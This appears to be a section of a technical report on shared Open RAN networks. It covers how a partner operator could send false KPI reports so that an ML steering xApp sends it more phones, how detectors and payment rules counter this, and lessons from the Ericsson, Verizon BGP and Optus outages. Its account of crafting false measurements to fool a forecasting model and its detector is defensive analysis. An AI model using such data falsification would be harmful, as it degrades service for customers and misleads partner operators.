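In the hosting arrangement that Katsis and colleagues describe, the host would probably run the arbiter that applies the rule, so the guest needs a way to check its decisions. An auditor could take the log of past conflicts, swap the companies' names and run the arbiter again. If any decision changes, the arbiter is biased. This test would miss a rule such as "the cell with more customers goes first", which doesn't depend on names but always helps the larger operator. The auditor should therefore also add up how much throughput each company gave up over a month.

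On its own cells, D can apply a rule that A and B have both signed, which puts emergency calls first, then promised service levels, then energy. The rule should include a waiting time longer than the measurement delay. D can't enforce anything on A's border cells, so the two companies need a promise instead. When A's system reports that a cell can take two more phones, the message should include an expiry time, and A should keep the cell's power steady until then.

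A could also offer six places at 40 watts for a fee. The extra 30 watts of transmit power use 0.03 kilowatt-hours in an hour, which costs about one cent at €0.30 per kilowatt-hour. The base station draws more power than it transmits, but the cost is still small. If A refuses a fee that easily covers it, A probably cares more about not helping B's customers than about saving energy, and the companies should settle that in their sharing agreement.

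## Detecting a partner that reports false measurements

If D pays A for every phone that A's border cells take over, A has a reason to attract more phones than those cells can serve well. Each extra phone brings in a fee and costs A almost nothing in electricity. D's xApp uses A's own figures to calculate how many phones to send, so A can earn more by making its cells look better than they are.

### How a sound model sends phones to the wrong cell

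At 10 watts, A's border cell in the power-saving example could carry 6 Mbit/s, enough for two distant phones at 3 Mbit/s each. Suppose A reports that it has room for six. The xApp moves six phones, which is the right decision given that report, and each phone gets 1 Mbit/s. The false report causes this failure, without any poisoned training or conflict between honest controllers. Signatures don't help, because the report does come from A's equipment. Katsis and colleagues note that 3GPP and the O-RAN ALLIANCE provide secure transport, mutual authentication and integrity protection, but no trust model that adapts to a network with many owners.

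The payment rule determines which way a partner would lie. If B pays D a flat fee, B gains by overstating the load on its own cells, so that D's cells keep carrying B's customers. But if B earns a fee for each phone it serves, it gains by understating that load. D therefore has to know how each partner makes money before deciding what to look for.

### The Rogue Cell experiment

In *Rogue Cell*, Aizikovich, Mimran and colleagues (2025) tested what a cell paid per user could gain by reporting false measurements. They assumed that customers pay their home operator, which pays another operator to serve them when its own network runs short of capacity.

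The researchers connected a wireless network simulator to the O-RAN Software Community's open-source RIC. Six cells served 50 phones that moved at random, and the cells regularly reported their KPIs to the RIC. One xApp picked out phones with unusual service. A second predicted the quality of experience (how good the service would seem to the user) that each neighbouring cell would give those phones. A third used the predictions to choose handovers, which the simulator carried out before the next round of reports.

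One cell then reported false KPIs. Its owner knew how the steering worked and chose figures that made the forecast for the cell too optimistic. The cell's average number of phones rose from 4.27 with honest reports to 10.61 with false ones, an increase of 148.5%. The paper wrongly gives the increase as 248.5%, which is the second average as a percentage of the first.

Almost all of the six extra phones came from one neighbour, whose average fell from 14.3 to 8.2. When two cells reported false measurements at once, both gained phones, and the same neighbour lost half of its own. The percentage increase is large partly because the dishonest cell started with so few phones. For a cell with 14, six more would be an increase of 43%. The results show the number of phones but not the service they received, so harm to customers is a plausible inference.

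### Learning what honest reports look like

Aizikovich and colleagues also built a detector, called MARRS, which could run as an xApp:

1. For each cell, it collects 11 measurements over a short period, including throughput, the number of phones arriving and leaving, and the average and spread of their signal strength.
2. An autoencoder, a neural network that compresses its input and then tries to rebuild it, learns the cell's normal pattern from honest reports.
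3. A second autoencoder receives the compressed version along with the average of the other cells' compressed versions. From these it tries to rebuild the cell's original measurements.
4. If the rebuilt figures differ from the reported ones by more than a set threshold, the detector marks the report as untrusted.

The second autoencoder is there because a false report can look normal by itself. For example, A's cell might often have spare capacity at night, but a report of spare capacity would be suspicious on an evening when every neighbouring cell is full.

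After training on 10,531 records, the detector caught every false report in the test, and 95.8% of its alarms were correct. Its accuracy was 99.2%, and its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.978.

The paper gives weaker evidence that the network-wide step helps. It lists 91.7% accuracy, 93.2% precision and 100% recall for a version without that step, but no test could produce all three figures. At 100% recall, every error is a false alarm, so 91.7% accuracy means that false alarms made up 8.3% of all reports. But at 93.2% precision, false alarms are only 6.8% of the alarms, so they can't be more than 6.8% of all reports.

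### What share of the alarms would be true

The paper doesn't give a false alarm rate for the full detector, but its other scores imply a rate of about 1%. At 99.2% accuracy, the detector makes eight errors in 1,000 reports, all of them false alarms. These eight are 4.2% of its alarms, so it raises about 190 alarms, of which 182 are correct. The other 818 or so reports are honest, and the detector wrongly flags eight of them.

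Roughly 18% of the reports in the test were false. If only one in 1,000 were false in service, the detector would catch all 100 false reports out of 100,000, but it would also flag about 1,000 of the 99,900 honest ones. Only about 9% of its alarms would be correct.

Aizikovich and colleagues reduce false alarms by judging several consecutive periods together, for example by raising an alarm only if most of them look wrong. In their test, this removed every false alarm but missed some additional attacks. However, even 3,000 independent honest sequences without a false alarm would only show that the false-alarm rate is probably below 0.1%. At that rate, about half the alarms could still be false. A festival would also make many consecutive honest reports look strange, so requiring a majority might not help when D most needs it.

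Other detectors have raised fewer false alarms, though in easier tests. Alimohammadi, Chatzimiltis and colleagues (2025), in *KPI Poisoning*, emulated 50 phones and three base stations for three hours and inflated some of the KPIs by factors of 1.2 to 1.5. Their detector caught between 62% and 99% of the falsified records. It did worst when the inflation was small and it had few consecutive records to examine.

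*Towards a Multi-Layer Defence Framework* (Alimohammadi, Mayhoub and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up that used ten records at a time, reported detection rates of 98% to 99% and false alarm rates of 0.01% to 0.02%. If one report in 1,000 were false, 83% to 91% of alarms would be true. The whole framework delayed the data by less than 80 milliseconds for 500 phones, which most xApps could tolerate. But the emulation left out radio effects such as fading, which make honest measurements irregular, and the test used the same kind of falsification that the detector had trained on. If real radio conditions raised the false alarm rate to 1%, the share of true alarms would fall back to about 9%.

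### A partner that knows about the detector

The dishonest cell in *Rogue Cell* adapted its reports to the forecasting model but not to the detector. A real partner would probably know that D checks its figures, and might know how, since the companies would have to agree on the checks. It could then tell smaller lies, but these would bring it fewer phones, so a detector could be useful even if it only limited the size of the lie. Nobody has yet measured how much a partner could still gain while avoiding detection. Alimohammadi and colleagues warn that their detector may miss slow, stealthy changes.

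False reports can also corrupt the detector's training data. If A understates its load from the first day, the detector learns the false pattern as normal and might raise an alarm when A starts reporting its true load. D should therefore collect the training data while an auditor is checking A's reports.

There appears to be no publicly documented case of an operator falsifying KPIs to gain users through a shared RIC. In November 2026, *From Telemetry to Intelligence* still listed false KPIs as a threat to Open RAN, without showing that operators had sent any. The closest live example is Helium, a wireless network with many independent owners, who earn rewards for coverage and for the data their hotspots carry. *Helium moves up market* (Fellah, 2026) reports that Helium is now pitching Wi-Fi capacity with real-time quality controls to mobile carriers.

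Helium pays more for coverage in some places than in others. In a proposal to the network's members, @zer0tweets and @jpad (2024) warned that this gave owners a reason to misstate where their hotspots were. Helium later introduced a check for the best-paid areas, then acknowledged in a subsequent proposal that cheats had moved to areas it did not cover. These owners lied about locations, not load, and a mobile operator has more to lose than someone with a few hotspots. Still, the case shows that people falsify reports for network rewards and adapt to partial checks.

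### Measurements that the partner does not control

The simplest way for D to test A's report is to check the throughput of the phones it sends to A. If A promised 3 Mbit/s and the phones repeatedly get 1 Mbit/s, D can detect the problem without a neural network. But D's RIC can no longer observe a phone once it moves to A's cell, so the evidence has to come from the phone.

*Trust-free Service Measurement and Payments for Decentralized Cellular Networks* (Anand, Arslan and colleagues, 2022) proposes that the phone and the network each measure the service. The customer pays in small units, such as every 10 megabytes, and either side can stop as soon as the two measurements disagree, so a cheat gains at most one unit. On a prototype with base stations around a campus, the two sides' counts of data used differed by less than 1.5% when the network counted at the base station. Counts from the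 core network could be much further off when the signal was weak, because they included data that never reached the phone. D and A should therefore count at the base station and allow a small tolerance to avoid disputes over honest differences.

A phone can report false figures too, so Helium compares records from different companies. Helium Mobile's *What is the CDR Verification Process?* explains that when a subscriber uses a hotspot, call records show whether the phone also used a partner network's tower nearby. The hotspot's owner can't easily change that tower's location. The 2024 proposal applied a similar test to the phones themselves by comparing a week of their GPS positions with the towers they had used.

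In the rural district, D could put a few of its own test phones near the border, which would avoid collecting customers' traffic data. A might recognise the phones and give them better service, so D should move them around, change their SIM cards, and ask some customers to volunteer measurements.

An auditor can also compare A's reports with the raw counters in its equipment. If A reported false measurements in 5% of quarter-hours, a random sample of 60 quarter-hours would have about a 95% chance of including at least one of them. A must not know the sample in advance, and the auditor needs to read the counters directly, because A could alter an exported file.

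A US case shows how far reports can differ from measurements on the ground. In December 2018 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the telecoms regulator, began investigating coverage maps that mobile operators had submitted for a rural subsidy programme. According to Benton Institute's *Confirmed*, only 62.3% of the staff's drive tests reached the minimum speed the maps predicted, and only 45% did for U.S. Cellular. Benton Institute also reports that FCC staff recommended a team to audit such maps, with money for further drive tests.

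### Paying for the service delivered

D can also change the payment rule so that a false report earns less. Suppose A's cell can carry 6 Mbit/s, as before, and D could pay 3 cents an hour per phone, 1 cent an hour per Mbit/s delivered, or 3 cents an hour for each phone that gets 3 Mbit/s.

| What D pays for | A truthfully reports two places | A falsely reports six places |
|---|---|---|
| Each phone served | 6 cents | 18 cents |
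| Each Mbit/s delivered | 6 cents | 6 cents |
| Each phone that gets 3 Mbit/s | 6 cents | Nothing |

Payment by traffic removes A's gain in this case only because the cell is full. If the cell had spare capacity, A could still earn more by drawing phones away from a better cell. *Towards scalable user-deployed ultra-dense networks* (2020) describes a prototype that paid a neutral host in proportion to the traffic it carried and used a monitoring program on the customer's phone as a check. This check would stop the host from inventing traffic, but not from attracting phones it serves badly.

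Payment by delivered quality is the best of the three rules against false reports. However, A might refuse phones with a weak signal, even if no other cell could serve them. D could pay a reduced rate for those phones, or require A to accept emergency calls and phones without another usable cell.

A payment rule meant to discourage false reports can also end up encouraging them. Solana Compass describes a draft Helium proposal from August 2026 that would pay owners per gigabyte but multiply the rate by up to five according to the value of the location, which would again give owners a reason to misstate where they are.

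### How large the penalty has to be

Suppose a false report gains A 100 and D has a 20% chance of catching it. With a penalty F, A's expected loss is 0.2 × F, so lying stops being profitable only if

0.2 × F ≥ 100, which means F ≥ 500.

A breaks even at a penalty of 500, so the contract should set it somewhat higher. If A must also return the 100 when D catches it, A breaks even at a further penalty of 400. Better checks reduce the penalty needed. With a 50% chance of being caught, the break-even penalty falls from 500 to 200. A lower penalty is useful because a small operator may be unable to pay a very large one, and a court may refuse to enforce it.

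As with a rejected model update, an alarm alone should not trigger the penalty. If A sends an honest report every 15 minutes, a detector with a 1% false alarm rate would flag about one of its 96 reports a day. At 500 per alarm, A would lose about 480 a day despite reporting truthfully. After an alarm, D should instead send fewer phones to that cell and check the phones' own measurements. If these also disagree with A's report, the auditor can examine the counters.

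Helium has a graduated system of this kind. Under the rule described in Helium Mobile's *What is HIP-131?*, a hotspot in a high-reward area that fails verification loses its coverage rewards but can still earn money for the data it carries. The owner can dispute the decision, and the hotspot regains its coverage rewards once it passes.

The contract also has to define how A calculates each figure. The FCC ran drive tests, but its investigation did not establish that the operators had clearly broken a specific rule, according to IEEE ComSoc Technology Blog's *FCC*. The operators had used standard models of how radio signals spread, and U.S. Cellular said it had warned that the FCC's own instructions would overstate coverage. A could defend an optimistic load figure in the same way if the contract only required it to report "spare capacity". The contract should instead require A to report how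 many more phones the cell can serve at 3 Mbit/s each, at its current power, for the next five minutes.

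## Learning from real outages between companies

Most evidence on AI controllers comes from simulations and test networks. But real networks have already failed because one company's automated systems relied on another company's software or messages, and regulators and the companies have described how. The three main cases here were not AI failures, but they are useful because a shared network with AI controllers has the same kinds of dependence between companies.

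### One expired certificate, many operators

At 4:30 am on 6 December 2018, customers of the UK operator O2 began to lose mobile data. O2's core network used Ericsson software to manage phones' connections as they moved. The software failed when its security certificate, a type of digital credential, expired. According to Ofcom's *O2 network outage* (2019), the UK regulator's decision on the case, the outage lasted almost 23 hours. It affected all 25 million of O2's direct customers, as well as customers of other brands on its network. O2 and Ericsson needed about 12 hours to find a fix that worked.

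At 1:39 p.m. in Tokyo (4:39 a.m. in London), SoftBank detected failures in all its Ericsson packet switches, and its 4G service stopped across Japan for nearly four and a half hours. SoftBank's *Apology for Mobile Communication Service Troubles* (2018) reports that the same fault hit operators in 11 countries, but doesn't give the number of users affected. Measurements in OpenSignal's *Multiple operators across the globe hit simultaneously by Ericsson network outage* (2018) show a sudden loss of 4G at O2, SoftBank and Vietnam's Mobifone. Ericsson's *Update on software issue impacting certain customers* (2018) traces the fault to two versions of the company's software.

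A shared supplier can make separate networks fail at the same time. Suppose two networks each fail on one day in 1,000. If the failures are independent, both networks fail on the same day about once in a million days. If a shared component causes every failure, they fail together once in 1,000 days. SoftBank had switches in both Tokyo and Osaka, but the distance did not help because the switches ran the same software.

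If A bought C's model for its own network, a fault in the model could disrupt A's border cells and D's cells on the same evening. D should ask whose software runs A's cells before relying on them as backup. The joint forecast creates a similar risk even without a common vendor, because A, B and D would all run the same model.

Ordinary testing would probably miss a fault like Ericsson's. SoftBank's software had run for nine months without this failure, so a limited release of a few weeks would not have revealed it. D should ask C for a list of every certificate, licence and model that expires, and test the xApp with the clock set past each expiry date. Models can expire too, because 3GPP's procedure lets a model's supplier limit how long it is valid.

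### The routes that Verizon passed on

The internet consists of separately owned networks that use the Border Gateway Protocol (BGP) to announce to one another which addresses they can reach. If a router has two routes to an address, it uses the one that covers the smaller block of addresses.

In June 2019 DQE Communications, an internet provider in Pennsylvania, was using an automated optimiser that steered traffic by splitting other networks' address blocks into smaller ones. It split a block of 4,096 addresses belonging to Cloudflare, a company that delivers and protects websites, into two blocks of 2,048. The routes to these smaller blocks were meant only for use inside DQE's network, but DQE sent them to a customer, Allegheny Technologies. Allegheny passed them to its other provider, Verizon, which passed them to much of the internet. Routers prefer routes to smaller blocks, so traffic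 for Cloudflare, Amazon and others went into networks that were too small to carry it.

Cloudflare's *How Verizon and a BGP Optimizer Knocked Large Parts of the Internet* reports that Cloudflare lost about 15% of its global traffic at the worst point of the route leak. Levy (2019), in *The deep-dive into how Verizon and a BGP Optimizer Knocked Large Parts*, used public routing archives to work out that the leak lasted from 10:34 to 12:38 UTC. It affected about 2,400 networks, but neither account estimates how many people were affected. Levy also worked for Cloudflare, which had an interest in blaming someone else, but he published his commands so that others could check the analysis.

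Verizon could have stopped the leak by limiting the number of routes it accepted from Allegheny. It could also have compared the routes with a public registry, which did not list Cloudflare among the networks behind DQE. AT&T used a simple filter to reject routes that had passed through another large provider in an implausible order, and its traffic was unaffected.

Nobody in this chain seems to have lied, unlike the dishonest cell in the *Rogue Cell* experiment. The optimiser's output was useful inside DQE but harmful outside it. A load forecast that A produces for its own planning could cause similar trouble if D's xApp treated it as a live measurement. A should mark such data as internal, and D should reject any message whose type, cell or time does not match what A has agreed to send. D should check even a trusted partner's messages this way, because the partner may be passing on someone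 else's mistake.

### The safety limit that disconnected Optus

At 4:05 am on 8 November 2023, the Australian operator Optus lost its mobile, internet and fixed-line services nationwide. According to the Parliament of Australia's *The Optus network outage*, Optus's parent company, Singtel, was upgrading software on its international network. The upgrade took one link out of use, so routing information reached Optus through another link with a different configuration. The number of routes exceeded a preset safety limit on about 90 Optus routers, which all disconnected themselves from the core of the network.

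Optus restarted about 100 devices at 14 locations by hand before declaring the outage over at 4 p.m. The outage affected an estimated 10.2 million subscribers and 400,000 small businesses. According to *Optus pays $12 million penalty for Triple Zero outage* (2024), from the Australian telecoms regulator ACMA, 2,145 people could not reach the emergency service.

Cloudflare also recommended that Verizon set a limit on routes. A limit on Verizon's connection to Allegheny would have cut off one customer. Many of Optus's core routers had similar limits, so one surge tripped them all. Optus's chief executive said her team had not known about this failsafe. Cisco, which made the routers, said they had performed as configured.

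Optus's 4G and 5G towers shut down automatically, but some 3G equipment kept transmitting even though it couldn't carry calls, which made the emergency-call problem worse. According to a government review, some phones therefore stayed with Optus and did not look for another network. A cell that can't carry calls should stop broadcasting so that phones can switch to another network.

D's own limits on C's xApp could cause a smaller version of this failure. During a festival, every neighbouring cell could exceed the 80% load limit at once, and the limit would block moves that would have saved calls. In that case, D should keep the cells running and fall back on the conventional handover rule. D should also rehearse all the limits tripping at once, because testing one cell at a time would not reveal this problem.

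### Two incidents from 2025

The published accounts of two more recent incidents do not attribute them to AI. On 20 May 2025, a network in the Asia-Pacific region sent a BGP message with a corrupted field. *Beyond origin validation* (Servillo, Spadaccino and colleagues, 2026) describes how the effect depended on the make of router. Cisco and Nokia routers discarded the field, Juniper routers passed it on intact, and Arista routers reset their connections. Within ten seconds, the routing system produced more than 150,000 updates, and connections dropped at companies including Starlink and Disney. The mix of vendors limited how many routers failed, but it also let unaffected Juniper routers carry the message to vulnerable Arista routers.

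The other incident was a second Optus outage, on 18 September 2025, which again left people unable to reach the emergency service. ACMA (2026) took Optus to court over it in July 2026, alleging 1,005 breaches. ACMA's announcement does not state the cause.

An outage caused by an AI controller might look like an ordinary configuration error in a public report. Servillo and colleagues note that almost every routing incident of the less protected kinds could have an innocent explanation, such as a script that ran twice or a vendor's bug. Investigators can tell an outage caused by an AI controller from an ordinary error only if the shared network's logs record whether a person, a script or a model made each change.

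### What signed routes can and cannot stop

In internet routing, independent companies can verify only part of what they tell one another. The holder of an address block can publish a signed record that names the network allowed to announce the block and the smallest piece of it that may be announced. A router that checks these records can reject a route that names the wrong origin network or covers too small a piece. If no record exists, the router accepts the route as before.

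Most address blocks now have such a record. In APNIC's *IPv4 Routing Table Report* (2026) for 5 December 2026, 71% of about 1.09 million IPv4 routes had a valid signed origin, 0.2% conflicted with a record and 29% had no record. Checking routes against these records is less common than signing. Servillo and colleagues cite a study of more than 28,000 networks in which 36.2% did not check and only 12.3% had full protection. Partial checking still helps. Kentik (2025), a network monitoring company, found in 2022 that invalid routes spread at most half as far as others.

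The check covers only the origin and the address block in the claim. In August 2022, an attacker announced addresses belonging to Amazon and falsely listed an Amazon network as the route's origin. Ipregistry's *RPKI Covers 67% of Routes, But Four Attack Classes Slip Right Past* (2026) explains that the route passed as valid and that the attacker stole about $235,000 from users of a cryptocurrency service.

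In a newer type of record, called ASPA, each network lists its providers so that others can check a route's path. A route should normally climb from customers to providers, cross the top at most once and then descend. Zhang and Herdes explain in *ASPA* that a route which descends to a customer and climbs again is a leak. In the 2019 leak, routes went down to Allegheny and then up to Verizon.

| Incident | Signed origins | Path records, if widely used |
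|---|---|---|
| 2019 leak | Could stop Cloudflare's routes, but only because the optimiser had split the blocks | Could stop it |
| 2022 theft | Accepted the forged route | Could stop it |
| May 2025 corrupted message | No protection | No protection |

Adoption of path records is growing from a very low level. APNIC's *RPKI's 2025 year in review* (2026) put it at about 0.5% of networks early in the year. By 26 July it had reached 2.54%, according to Ipregistry, which cites figures from the network company Hurricane Electric. Even with path records, a provider can still invent a link to another network to attract its own customer's traffic, and a valid path does not prove that the data follow it.

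The signature on C's xApp identifies only its source, as a signed origin does. If every company that handled a load report signed it, the signatures would resemble a path record, but they would not show that A's figure was true.

Servillo and colleagues conclude from the slow progress that stronger designs failed to spread when they needed nearly everyone to take part, while weaker ones spread when each network could adopt them by itself. A group of operators should therefore begin with checks that benefit the company making them, even if its partners do nothing.

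Verification can also cause an outage if someone tampers with the records it relies on. In January 2024, an intruder changed the signed records of Orange's Spanish network, so other networks rejected its genuine routes and customers lost internet access. If D automatically blocks any model whose hash is not on an approved list, someone who can edit the list can switch off steering across the district. D should require two people to approve any change to the list.

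### Who was held responsible

Ericsson apologised for the 2018 outage, but Ofcom investigated O2. It found no breach, because O2 had a contract that covered testing and acceptance, tested the software thoroughly and responded quickly. Nobody had told O2 about the built-in certificate, and O2's tests were not designed to find such a fault. Ofcom stressed that an operator "cannot contract out of its statutory obligations", and said it would in future expect operators to seek specific assurances about certificates. An operator that suffered the same fault today would have a weaker defence. Similarly, a regulator may excuse the first AI controller failure of a new kind, but is less likely to excuse one that researchers or a supplier had already warned about.

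Cloudflare publicly blamed Verizon for not filtering the routes in the 2019 leak, but mentioned no penalty or compensation in either of its accounts. It reached DQE by phone and persuaded it to stop sending the routes, but more than eight hours after the leak began, Verizon had not replied. Each company in a shared network should name someone who can cut off a faulty feed at any hour.

Optus paid penalties of more than A$12 million for the 2023 outage, and its chief executive resigned. Optus first blamed the routing changes. Singtel replied that its upgrade was not the root cause, and Optus then said that the upgrade was the trigger and its own routers were the root cause. A contract that makes whoever caused the failure pay would lead to the same argument. Giving each company a separate duty is better. A must announce changes to its reports in advance and keep them within an agreed rate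 and range, and D must keep its cells working if A fails in its duty.

Compensation was small compared with the disruption. The Parliament of Australia's *Optus' response to the network outage* records that Optus offered most customers extra data because a refund for the day would have been only A$1 or A$2 each. Nine days after the outage, Optus had paid A$36,000 in financial compensation. Optus also pointed out that NBN Co, which sells it wholesale broadband, limits its liability for an outage to a refund of fees.

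Under a similar clause, A would recover very little from D. If A pays D €30,000 a month, it would get back €500 for a 12-hour outage and would still be accountable to its regulator and customers. A should negotiate a higher limit for failures that block emergency calls, and D needs matching terms with C, because A has no contract with C. C may be too small to pay a large claim, so its contract with D should also require insurance.

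A also needs D's records to meet its own duties. Australian operators must check on the welfare of people whose emergency calls failed in a large outage. Optus first counted only 229 such calls because of a mistake in a database search, then raised the figure to at least 2,697. ACMA found that Optus had missed 369 of the required checks. In the rural district, D would hold much of the evidence of which calls failed on its cells. If A has a similar duty, the contract should require D to send the phone numbers of A's affected customers within hours, and the companies should settle the legal basis for sharing them in advance.
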